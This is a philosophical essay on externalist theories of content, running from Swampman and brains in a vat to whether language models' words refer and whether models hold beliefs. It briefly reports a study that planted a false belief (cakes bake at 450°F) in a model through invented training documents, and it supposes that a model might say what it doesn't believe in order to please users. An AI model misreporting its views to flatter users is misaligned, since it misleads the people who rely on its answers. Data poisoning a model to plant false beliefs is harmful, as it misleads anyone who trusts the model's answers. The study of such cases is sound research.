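Millikan and Davidson both accept that a being like Swampman has no beliefs, but for different reasons. Millikan had described a similar chance double in 1984 and said that it would have no ideas, beliefs or hopes. She was mainly concerned with the missing evolutionary past, while Davidson was concerned with the missing personal one. On Millikan's view, thinking is no more the function of Swampman's brain than making good soup for cannibals is. He can't use his brain correctly or incorrectly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and Millikan infers that he doesn't think at all.

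Millikan recognizes that this could be merely a dispute about the word "thinking", and tries to show that it isn't. A real kind, in Millikan's sense, is a group whose members resemble each other for a reason, so that examining some tells us about the rest. Humans form a real kind because of their shared history of copying and selection. Davidson and Swampman form another because they have the same inner structure. But no real kind narrower than *physical object* includes both Swampman and people in general. We can infer that Swampman salivates from knowing that Davidson does, but only because Swampman happens to match Davidson. Millikan concludes that human psychology does not apply to Swampman. Karen Neander, whom Millikan cites, pointed out that biologists' definition of a species also excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*.

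This doesn't yet show that he has no thoughts. Intelligent creatures that evolved on another planet wouldn't belong to our species either, but they could surely have beliefs. Millikan can answer that they would have their own history of selection. But then the argument depends on the claim that nothing counts as thinking unless it has a purpose, which people who regard Swampman as a thinker will reject.

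According to *What really lives in the swamp?* (Richmond 2023), teleosemanticists reply that their theory applies only to actual creatures. They argue that representation is a scientific kind, so we can learn nothing about it from an unreal and unrealistic creature. David Papineau, the best-known defender of this reply, argues that imaginary cases can no more refute teleosemantics than they could refute the discovery that water is H2O.

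The reply is reasonable for a theory about what representation is in the creatures that science studies. But it is awkward for an externalist, because Twin Earth is imaginary too. Anyone who dismisses Swampman as imaginary needs a reason other than Twin Earth to believe that duplicates can differ in content. The reply is especially hard to combine with McGinn's weak thesis, which is about what a thinker would lack in a world without the relevant item.

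One option is to let functions arise through learning or present use. Fred Dretske held that learning during a creature's own lifetime can give its inner states functions. Swampman could then acquire contentful states as he learned which of his responses worked. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* offers a related compromise, on which content depends on structures that have continued to exist for a reason that gives them a function, and how they first arose matters less. If one of Swampman's states persists because it keeps helping him find food, it could acquire a function even though it began by accident.

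These proposals would give Swampman beliefs eventually, but not at the moment he leaves the swamp. A theory on which he has beliefs immediately would have to define functions without referring to the past. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait has a function if it tends to help its owner survive in its natural habitat. Swampman's heart would then have the function of pumping blood as soon as it existed. But this theory requires an account of what his natural habitat is, and Millikan's objection about normal conditions applies to it too.

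### Putnam's brains in a vat

Unlike Swampman, a brain in a vat cannot walk up to a tree. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagined that all sentient creatures had always been brains in a vat of nutrients, with a computer stimulating their nerve endings. It seems to them that they see trees and talk with each other. Putnam stipulated that the machinery exists by chance, because a programmer who had seen trees might have given the brains an indirect connection to trees.

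He also imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happened to look like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, since it has never had anything to do with him. Putnam argued that mental images and words don't refer to things by resemblance either. He made the same point about a machine that could hold a conversation. His argument about the vat is roughly this:

1. A word can refer to vats only if its user has the right kind of causal connection with vats.
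2. A lifelong brain in a vat doesn't have that connection, so its word "vat" doesn't refer to vats.
3. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking that it is a brain in a vat. It may be thinking that it is a brain in a vat *in the image*, meaning in the world that the computer makes it seem to see, and that is false.
4. If a thinker isn't a brain in a vat, the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false in its ordinary meaning.
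5. So either way, anyone who thinks "I am a brain in a vat" is thinking something false.

The argument applies only to brains that have always been in vats. It shows that such a brain couldn't think that it was in a vat, not that the situation is impossible.

The right kind of connection has to be fairly specific. The vat keeps the brain alive, so vats exist in the brain's world and, on a loose reading of "interacts", the brain has interacted with one. It therefore meets both of McGinn's conditions. Putnam answered that all the brain's words depend on the vat, so this dependence doesn't connect the word "vat" to vats in particular. A strong externalist needs a similar restriction, or the strong condition would be too easy to satisfy.

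Critics have often replied that if Putnam's argument worked, people couldn't know what their own words meant. In *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Ludwig (1992) rejects this criticism but objects to how Putnam argues for line 1.

Suppose instead that surgeons removed Ruth's brain last night and connected it to such a computer. Her word "tree" still refers to trees, and she still believes that water is wet. If she suspects that she is a brain in a vat, she is right. Most of her beliefs about her present surroundings, however, are false. After many years, her words might come to refer to states of the computer, much as "water" might come to refer to a different substance for people who have settled on Twin Earth.

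Line 1 also applies to thoughts about trees, and here it makes a difference whether the world contains any:

| | Right kind of contact with trees | Trees exist in its world | Can it think about trees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's brain, removed last night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lifelong vat brain, with trees outside | No | Yes | Not on Putnam's view; the weak thesis leaves it open |
| Lifelong vat brain, in a world without trees | No | No | Not on Putnam's view or on the weak thesis |

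The two lifelong brains can be exactly alike and receive the same stimulation. As with distant water and the dry planet, it is hard to see how trees that have never affected a brain could add anything to its thoughts.

The lifelong brains might still have many other thoughts. Davidson held that a creature's thoughts are about whatever systematically causes its experiences. On this view, a lifelong brain that seems to see a tree is thinking about some state of the computer, and it is usually right. If nothing systematically caused its experiences, it would have no thoughts and so could not be mistaken.

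But Davidson also required communication, so the number of brains matters. Putnam's brains influence each other through the computer and could perhaps triangulate on its states. A single brain with only simulated companions would be in the same position as the lifelong Crusoe, however rich its experiences were.

### Which thoughts, and any thoughts at all

Externalists have used these cases to argue both that the world determines which contents a thinker's thoughts have and that having any thoughts requires some contact with the world. Bridges (2001), in *Locating Thought*, calls the second claim "transcendental". Twin Earth supports only the first, because Oscar and his twin both have thoughts.

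| Claim | What it requires of a would-be believer |
|---|---|
| The world selects which content a thinker has | For certain contents, the right relation to certain things; nothing for being a believer in general |
| Some contact is needed for any thought | Causal relations of the right kind with something in the surrounding world |
| Davidson's version of the contact claim | A causal history that includes communicating with someone else about shared objects |

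McGinn's weak thesis requires certain items to exist in a believer's world, but it doesn't require the believer to have had contact with them, even if the thesis holds for every content. It would rule out belief only for someone whose world contained none of those items, and Swampman and Putnam's brains don't live in such a world.

Bridges considers two main ways to support the contact claim. One is to hold that facts about content reduce to facts stated without mentioning minds, such as causal relations between inner states and outside things. Bridges objects that this would make us give up our ordinary explanations of why those relations hold. Ruth's thoughts about mice tend to occur when mice are around, and we normally explain this by saying that she sees the mice and realizes what they are. If having thoughts about mice consisted in that pattern, we could no longer explain the pattern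 by what she sees and thinks.

The other way is Davidson's argument from interaction with other creatures. Bridges objects that it moves without good reason from claims about what anyone could *know* about a creature's thoughts to a claim about whether the creature has any. Davidson insisted that his point wasn't about verification, but he often supported it by saying we would have no grounds for choosing one cause over another. Even if we have no such grounds, it doesn't follow that no cause is the right one. Bridges thinks Kripke's work on following rules comes closest to supporting the contact claim but also falls short.

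Recanati's worry that unconnected concepts would be meaningless symbols is still a reason to take the contact claim seriously. The claim matters most in Swampman's first instant, before any light has reached his eyes. Suppose he is then in exactly the state Davidson would have been in while wondering whether 91 is a prime number. The contact claim implies that he isn't wondering anything. The claim that the world selects contents gives no reason to deny that he is wondering whether 91 is prime, unless numbers or the concept of a prime depend on surroundings.

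## What a language model's words and inner states are about

A language model has nothing much like the human speaker's brain that Swampman has, but unlike him it has a past, since its training connects it to centuries of human writing. The model is a neural network, a program that turns text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and transforms them using billions of adjustable settings, called weights. In pretraining, engineers run the network on text from books and websites and keep adjusting the weights so that it better predicts the next word or piece of a word. They usually train it further to hold conversations or carry out tasks. When its output contains the word "water", we can ask whether the word is about water and whether any state inside the network is. These are separate questions, and answering them doesn't settle whether the model believes anything.

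Putnam discussed a simpler machine of this kind in the brains-in-a-vat chapter of *Reason, Truth and History*. It could hold a typed conversation about apples but had no eyes, ears or hands. Putnam denied that its word "apple" referred to apples, mainly because it would have gone on producing the same remarks if every apple had vanished. He granted that its programmers had seen apples but thought this link far too weak for its words to refer to them. Davidson took a similar view in "Turing's Test". He argued that typed answers don't show how a speaker's words are connected with the things around the speaker, which is what an interpreter most needs to see.

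Putnam's reason seems to rule out too much. After the last dodo died, people in Europe were still talking about dodos, even though for a long time the extinction made no difference to what they said. And if other speakers can connect a person with elms that the person couldn't recognize, we need an explanation of why they can't do the same for a machine.

### Words with a history

Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* retells a 2020 example in which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare a language model to a very intelligent octopus. The octopus eavesdrops on messages between people on land until it can imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly. But it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the word means. They think a language model is in the same position because it learns only which words tend to occur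 together.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use the externalist theories of Putnam and Kripke to answer the question in their title, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Suppose that Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, saying that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts the sentence to a friend. His message makes a false claim about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, even though Luke has never met Peano and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of someone else. If ants happened to leave marks in the sand that looked like the same sentence, the marks would not be about anyone.

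Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back, through other people, to Peano. The ants have no such connection. A model's training text comes from the same people as Luke's sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that a model receives not only the shapes of words but shapes "with particular histories of referential use". On externalist theories, such a history can fix what a word refers to even if the user has no access to that history.

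This doesn't show that the octopus could *learn* which things are coconuts, but Luke couldn't pick Peano out of a crowd either. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the word refers, and they leave open whether the model itself refers to anything by using it. They also don't conclude that models' words do refer, since that depends on whether a model belongs to the community that passes the word along.

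Their last example is Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber where his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. He learns to use it well and eventually sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that when Izzy writes about Peano, he refers to Peano. The example is a good answer to the view that isolation alone prevents reference. It is less useful for deciding whether a model is like Izzy, because he is a human who plainly wants something, which may be why we so readily count him as a speaker.

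Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, had already defended externalism for AI systems that hardly use words. In their example, a program called SmartCredit gives Lucie a score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her credit. She can't learn this from the arithmetic inside the network, because the same program might have assessed people's political affiliation if its programmers had trained it on other data. The explanation has to include its training, in which the programmers adjusted the network until its scores matched those that human assessors had given in millions of old cases.

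Cappelen and Dever think that externalists have built too much human psychology into their theories and should remove it before applying them to machines. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) explains that Cappelen and Dever adapt Evans's theory of names to say that a system can denote whatever is the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that effects don't generally represent their causes. This is a fair objection to a purely causal theory, since a puddle doesn't represent the rain. Something about how the system uses the effect has to matter too.

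### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

Kripke thought that a hearer borrows a name only if they intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor when calling the aardvark. If a language model has no intentions, it seems unable to borrow names. Gary Ostertag has raised this objection against externalists in a paper whose subtitle includes "some negative results."

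Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, because small children use names successfully without being able to explain what a speech community is. At most, one could require an implicit tendency to conform to how others use a word. They leave open whether models have this tendency.

Koch argues that a model doesn't need an intention to conform to a name's past use, even if models have no mental states. Koch first separates picking up a name from using it later. People use familiar names automatically, so later uses can't each require a new intention to conform. It is enough that the speaker doesn't decide to use the name differently. But when someone first picks up a name, something has to keep their future use in line with past use. An intention does this in people, and pretraining does it in a model, because engineers adjust the network to continue text the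 way its human writers did. According to Koch, Kripke introduced the intention only to exclude cases like the aardvark, and a model's design excludes them too.

A language model's design doesn't completely rule out changes in what a name refers to. A user can tell a chatbot that "Napoleon" is now the name of an aardvark, and the chatbot will use the name that way for the rest of the conversation. Koch could answer that the user has introduced a new name, and that without such an instruction the old use continues. This seems right, but it means that the model's design preserves reference only by default.

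Jessica Pepp goes further and holds that mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a name, according to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026). She appeals to young children and to cases in which people refer without meaning to. On this view, a model's lack of intentions doesn't prevent it from borrowing a name. The view also explains why a random letter generator that happens to print "Napoleon" doesn't refer to anyone, since it isn't repeating anything. But it implies that a parrot's "Napoleon" would refer too. That is tolerable as long as the claim is only about the word, not about what the parrot has in mind.

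Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for the opposite conclusion, that a model's outputs mean nothing. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means that. Yet what she said is false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. Every use of a word therefore needs an intention to give it one meaning rather than another. The intention can be implicit. Sita has two concepts that go with "bat", and the one that led her to speak fixes what she meant.

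They give several reasons to think that a model has nothing equivalent. One is that "bat" enters the network as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. But Millière and Buckner explain that each layer adjusts a word's vector in light of the words around it, so by the later layers "bat" can correspond to quite different states in a passage about caves and a passage about baseball. Another reason is that the same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in it registers that its inputs are language. The same could be said, though, of the component that Davies imagined serving one creature's eyes and another creature's ears. The fact that a mechanism could have done a different job doesn't show that it represents nothing in the job it has.

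Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that two different states are not two concepts of bats unless they carry information about bats. So their argument depends on what a model's inner states represent, and how text enters the network doesn't settle that. They do explain well why model outputs are useful even if meaningless. Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text, give it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an *ersatz* meaning, and often learn something true by doing so.

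Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as the name "Peano", but object to extending it to language in general. But an internalist can still hold that a model's words have meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that the meaning of many expressions comes from their relations to other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about those relations. "Perpetual motion machine", for example, is meaningful although no such machine exists. Millière and Buckner doubt that relations between concepts are enough for meaning, because the theory behind this argument, by Ned Block, also required links to sensation and action.

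### Naming something new

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) explains how a model's text could be meaningful without the model intending anything. If a page of a biography blows into a broken photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. The copy's meaning is derivative, since it depends on what the biographer wrote. A program that copied single words at random would also produce words that refer. But if by luck it printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words would not form a statement, because nothing in the process connects them in the way a writer would.

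Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that these sentences are still derivatively meaningful, because whether they make sense depends on whether the model's training text did, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that language models can't be sensitive to whether text is intelligible. They imagine a language, English\*, whose sentences look exactly like English ones but have wildly different meanings. A model trained on English\* would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. The objection seems to fail because the example changes only what the text means. Both the training text and the model's output would still make sense to people who speak English\*.

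Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a harder problem for derivative meaning. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and use it to state facts about them. The model described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. They call this the novel reference problem.

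An externalist could answer that the new name is shorthand for a description made of old words, which inherited their reference in the usual way. This answer has a small problem, because one of the clues, a famous pamphlet in defense of the third estate, fits the Abbé Sieyès better than Robespierre.

Lederman and Mahowald's second example does not rely on a historical person. A model makes a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe the picture. Suppose it draws a boat and names the mast "Tolly". The mast did not exist until the model produced it, so nobody can have referred to it before. Lederman and Mahowald did not test this task systematically, but they expected models to manage it. Millière and Buckner agree that models appear able to name things they have created.

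Perhaps human intentions supply the reference at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- *The people who rate answers in further training.* But a model that has had only pretraining can produce text that seems just as meaningful.
- *The people who built the model.* But one team might build a network to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same network as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second network's words referred.
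- *The user who wrote the request.* But a random process could have produced the same request.
- *The reader.* But readers can also make sense of marks that the wind has left in sand, and those marks don't refer to anything.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it may be simplest to credit the model with an intention to use the name for the mast. Pepp suggests a basic capacity to have a particular thing in mind, which is less than an intention.

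The boat also matters for McGinn's strong thesis. A text-only model has never interacted with a real mast, but it has interacted with the one in this drawing. The drawing consists of characters, and the model takes them in again each time it produces a new one. So when the model can't borrow its reference from anyone, it has still had direct contact with what it names.

### What an inner state carries and what it is for

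A word can refer to something even if no state of the system that printed it is about that thing, as with the photocopier. Philosophers therefore need a separate account of when a state inside a model represents something. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five things that researchers have meant by "grounding", including links between words and links between words and sensory states. They argue that only the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for is relevant here. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

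Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that theories of representation have converged on. Let R be a state of the network and X a feature of the world.

- **The information condition:** R reliably carries information about X.
- **The use condition:** the system uses that information, so that altering R changes its behavior in a way that makes sense if R is about X.

Researchers can test both conditions. When a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", it may do so because one of its states carries the information that the subject is plural. To test the information condition, researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to predict from the model's states whether the subject is singular or plural. To test the use condition, they erase this information and check whether the model then gets its verbs wrong. Experiments of this sort have found that models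 do make these errors after the information is erased.

A well-known experiment used a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's inner states. When they altered the state for one square, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board. So the network was using these states to produce legal moves.

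Meeting both conditions isn't enough, because a representation must also be able to be wrong. Teleosemantic theories explain error in terms of a state's function. A model has no evolutionary ancestors, so its functions have to come from training.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's words and inner states can be about things in the world. Text carries information about the world indirectly, because people write about water partly as a result of what water does. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts can be about it because they learned of it from others. The difficulty is showing that the model's states have a function connected with the world. Pretraining selects states that help to predict words, and Patrick Butlin has argued that this gives them no such function.

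Further training changes the goal to producing answers that raters prefer. Suppose raters prefer the answer that ice floats to the answer that it sinks. Their preference depends on what ice does, so training preserves states that help produce accurate answers because those states carry information about ice. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such states as having acquired a world-involving function.

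One objection is that raters reward answers they *believe* to be accurate, so if they all shared a false belief about ice, training would select states that supported it. Defenders can reply that a state can have the function of tracking ice because most of the answers raters approved were true, even if some were false. This reply is convincing for simple facts that raters can check, but much less so for topics on which they mostly repeat what they have read.

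Lederman and Mahowald's point about models without further training also applies here. If feedback gave inner states their content, the states of a network that had completed only pretraining would be about nothing outside language, even if its output were very similar to that of a network trained with feedback. Looking back on the paper in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in closed domains like board games, where tracking the position is the best way to predict the next move. It is less clear that prediction alone could make a network's states about water, since the network might predict most sentences about water from patterns in other sentences.

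A language model's states might also have contents that match no human concept. Its training might have led it to sort the world by features that help with prediction but that people have never needed to notice. That would be a version of the difficulty about Fido and the bone, since there might be no English that-clause that states the content correctly.

### The same weights on two planets

Suppose it is 1750 on Earth and Twin Earth, but both planets have computers. No one knows the chemistry of the local liquid, so the two planets' libraries match letter for letter. Engineers on each planet train a network on their whole library, starting from the same random weights and using the texts in the same order, so the two networks end up with identical weights. Both networks print "Water" when asked what fills the lakes.

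Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English\* resembles this case. They took the sameness of the weights as evidence that the model isn't sensitive to meaning. An externalist should reject this inference, because Oscar and Twin Oscar are also internally the same and yet mean different things by "water". If words inherit their reference, "water" refers to H2O in one network's output and to XYZ in the other's. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the networks' inner states differ in the same way, because H2O shaped the text that one was trained on and XYZ shaped the text that the other was trained on. An internalist will hold that whatever content the states have is the same in both networks.

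In a third case, an electrical fault on Earth fills a blank network with random numbers that, by an enormous coincidence, match those of the other two networks. This network is the counterpart of Swampman because, unlike an ordinary copy of the Earth network's file, it does not inherit the file's history.

The table shows which of the two liquids each network's states could be about, according to McGinn's theses.

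| | Network trained on Earth text | Network trained on Twin Earth text | Network produced by the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong thesis, if text counts as contact | H2O only | XYZ only | Neither |
| Strong thesis, if only direct contact counts | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Weak thesis | Either | Either | Either |

The question of whether text counts as contact also arises for people. If only direct contact counts, Luke can't think about Peano, which few externalists would accept. If contact through other speakers is enough for Luke, it would be arbitrary to deny that a network has such contact merely because it comes through text, since Luke also learned the name from a written sentence.

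Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge an important difference between Luke and a text-only model. Luke depends on others for "Peano" but not for everything, whereas the model depends on others for all its connections with things outside text. If Davidson was right that what people learn from books depends on their direct contact with other things, text can extend a thinker's contact with the world but can't provide all of it. The strong thesis leaves open whether text could provide all of it, because it sets a condition for each content separately and doesn't limit how many contents a thinker may get from others.

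Not every connection with water should count, either. Many data centers cool their computers with water, so a model may have a more direct physical connection with water than with any fact about it. This is the wrong kind of connection, like the one between Putnam's brain and the vat that keeps it alive.

The weak thesis gives the same result for all three networks, because both liquids exist in their universe. As with Oscar and his twin, it can't explain why one network's word should refer to H2O and the other's to XYZ. It can't exclude the network produced by the fault. Nor does it show that any of the networks has content, because anything in our world, including a bathroom scale, meets the condition for every real substance, whatever its history or internal workings.

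The weak thesis would prevent a network's states from being about something only in a world where that thing doesn't exist. Suppose the people in the barren universe, who are under the illusion that they have rivers, wrote the same books and trained a network on them. Its weights would again match those of the other networks, but on the weak thesis none of its states could be about water. The same would be true of the people who wrote the books, so the reason would not be that the network is a machine.

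McGinn thought that only the weak thesis holds for shape, so his view permits a text-only network to have states about squares without any contact with a square. But he relied on behavior to decide which shape a state represents, and a text-only network has no body to trace a square with. The closest it can come is to print characters in a square or write a program that draws one. This is at least behavior that suits a square, and the network could get it wrong.

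### Models that see, search and act

Putnam's machine and the networks of 1750 exchange only text. Many current systems also take in images, search the web, run programs and control other software. These abilities change a system's contact with the world in different ways.

A camera gives a system signals that water itself has just caused. That is closer to direct contact than a library is, but Coelho Mollo and Millière warn against assuming that images are enough. In their 2023 paper, they imagined a network trained on recordings of everything people see, hear and do. It could continue a recording so well that nobody would notice where its continuation began, and its states would link the word "water" with the sight and feel of water. But it would still only be predicting records of people's interactions with the world. Its states would need the right function as well as a richer input.

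Access to search addresses Putnam's complaint more directly. If every apple disappeared, people would write about it, and a system that looked up the latest news would produce different remarks about apples. The system would still rely on other people's reports, as most of us do for most news, but what it said about apples would now depend on whether there were any.

Acting matters most when success in action shapes the network itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a finished language model gains no new power to refer when engineers connect it to a robot and a separate controller turns its sentences into movements. They contrast this with recent models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, whose training combines images, language, the robot's joint positions and sequences of movements. Some states in such a model survive training because they help the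 robot achieve a physical result, such as putting a cup on a shelf. This is much closer to how an animal's states acquire their functions, and it doesn't depend on a rater's opinion of a sentence.

Such systems also make it harder to say what has the content, because one system may combine several models with a stored memory and programs the models can run. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the underlying model, to a component that makes plans, or to the whole arrangement as it works through a task. If different parts acquired their functions in different ways, no single answer will apply to all of them.

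Suppose finally that someone takes the Earth network, now with a camera, to a pond on Twin Earth, and it prints "There is water in the pond." If "water" keeps the reference it had in the training text, the sentence is false, like Mary's remark on the day she arrived. Using the network doesn't change its weights, so in that respect it would still be like Mary on that day even after 40 years at the pond. If engineers retrained it on the camera's recordings of the pond, XYZ would gradually replace H2O as the main source of the information associated with the word, and on Evans's account the word's reference would eventually change.

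## Whether a language model believes what it says

In 2025, researchers trained a language model on thousands of invented documents in which cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is about 350°F). The model then gave the higher temperature when asked, and used it in recipes and in code for an oven. Even if some of its inner states are about cakes, ovens and temperatures, that doesn't make them beliefs. Ruth could hope or imagine that there was water in the kettle without believing it, and a network could represent that cakes bake at 450°F only as a claim made in certain documents. Philosophers disagree about whether to look for the difference in what a model does or in what happens inside it.

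### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, holds that only facts near the surface matter to whether someone has a belief. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. The pattern allows exceptions, such as a tactful person keeping quiet in front of the friend. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in the brain makes a person an extravert, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever was going on inside.

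Suppose Trina believes that the dungarees are hideous, while Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different inner makeup. If we said that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would still want a word for what the two have in common. That word would be more useful than either of the others, because we care about other people's beliefs mainly to know what they will do, feel and infer. This is a good argument about what we want from the word "belief", but it doesn't justify ignoring a system's inner workings when we can observe only a little of its behavior, since those workings may be our best evidence of what it would do in other situations.

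Schwitzgebel counts conscious feelings among the relevant dispositions, so a system with no consciousness would be at best a borderline believer. Because he expects people to disagree for a long time about which machines are conscious, he introduces *belief\**, with an asterisk, which leaves consciousness out. A language model has a belief\* that P if:

- it consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, in answer to direct questions
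- it often does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing
- it rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from P
- it combines P with its other beliefs\* to reach conclusions that matter to its output
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and changed its answer to cobalt. He judged that the models of that time had something like a belief\* that Paris is the capital of France but generally fell short of belief\* on less familiar matters. He expected this to change fast, so his conditions for ascribing belief\* are of more lasting interest than his verdict on those models.

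The conditions don't mention a system's past. Schwitzgebel says that history matters only if the dispositions depend on it, as they might on some externalist views. This exception is important because a model's output counts as P only if its words mean P. An externalist can therefore accept all five conditions and still hold that two networks with identical weights have different beliefs\*.

### Representing and acting

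Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say that belief requires both inner representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models have inner representations on every leading theory of representation. Part of their evidence comes from a network trained on Othello moves. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers who trained the network left games that began with one of them out of the training data. The network played just as well in those games, so it can't simply have memorized sequences of moves.

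The second requirement is harder to meet. Interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together. On Robert Stalnaker's version, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, people who believe that P are inclined to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. On this view, a system that wanted nothing would have no beliefs, however much it represented.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. One study found that an early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers after playing the role of the second player. This shows that earlier play affected later play, but not that the model was pursuing a goal. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programs, provide better evidence of goal pursuit. They can divide a large task into parts, write the code, run tests and try something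 else when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent edited a file because it wanted the test to pass and believed that the fault was in that file.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. Users set the agent's goals, each session may start without memory of the last, and training seems to leave a mix of tendencies that depend heavily on how a request is worded. The first two are not very damaging, because an employee who follows instructions still has beliefs about the job, and so does a person who will forget it by tomorrow. The third is more serious, because if a small change of wording reverses what a model says and does, it is hard to see a single set of beliefs and goals behind its behavior.

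One reply is that every session is a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The second reply is possible, but it makes it very hard to test by behavior alone whether models have beliefs, since any inconsistency could count as insincerity. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have the stable dispositions that belief requires.

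### Updating against a shared world

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan objects that simple chatbots lack something any believer needs. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. A chatbot gives her the same answer. Bob could look at a map, ask someone or argue the point, but the model inside the chatbot only produces words that are likely to come next. An encyclopedia also contains this fact, but nobody thinks the encyclopedia believes it.

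Shanahan's main premise is that something counts as having beliefs about our shared world only if it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from that world. He distinguishes the bare model from the whole system built around it. He thinks it is a mistake even to look for beliefs in the bare model. He thinks a whole system could have them, though a simple chatbot doesn't.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that we can't infer how a network works from what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded reproduction, yet people keep track of what is true, partly because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. Keeping track of the truth might likewise help a network predict text. This answers the claim that a system that predicts words can't be sensitive to truth, but it doesn't answer the demand for updating.

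The philosopher Grace Helton similarly requires that believers be able to change their beliefs in response to strong counterevidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a model also adapts to what it reads during a conversation. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a test in which ordinary language models read long sequences of symbols from a process with hidden states. An ideal observer would revise the probability of each hidden state with each new symbol, and those probabilities are the "belief state" of the title. After at least 15,000 symbols, the researchers fitted a simple formula to the network's activity at 1,000 positions and used it to recover the probabilities at 4,000 others. So a model with fixed weights can keep a running estimate of something it never observes directly.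 The estimate concerned an artificial process, however, not anything like the location of Burundi.

Shanahan also considered systems with more access to the world. He thought it would be more tempting to say that a whole system had beliefs if it regularly consulted Wikipedia and corrected itself. He was wary of ascribing beliefs to systems that take in images, because a model might say "dog" whenever it detects a kennel. He was also wary of ascribing them to a robot called SayCan, in which a language model suggested actions, such as finding a sponge, and a separate component judged whether they were possible. The language model had learned from text alone, not by talking to people while doing things with them.

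The objection is much weaker against a current coding agent. When a test fails, the agent gets evidence from the program itself rather than from somebody's description of it, and it changes its diagnosis. Shanahan says his requirement is for having any beliefs at all, not for having a particular one. So a system that can revise its view of a program in this way has at least some of the required capacity, and it may also have beliefs that it has never checked, as Bob does about Burundi. The objection still applies to a model that can only answer from its weights, and perhaps to one that searches but repeats whatever it finds. Shanahan also argues that these systems don't share our way of life, which is a good reason to be careful about predicting what they will do, but not a strong reason to deny that they have beliefs.

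### How sure is the model?

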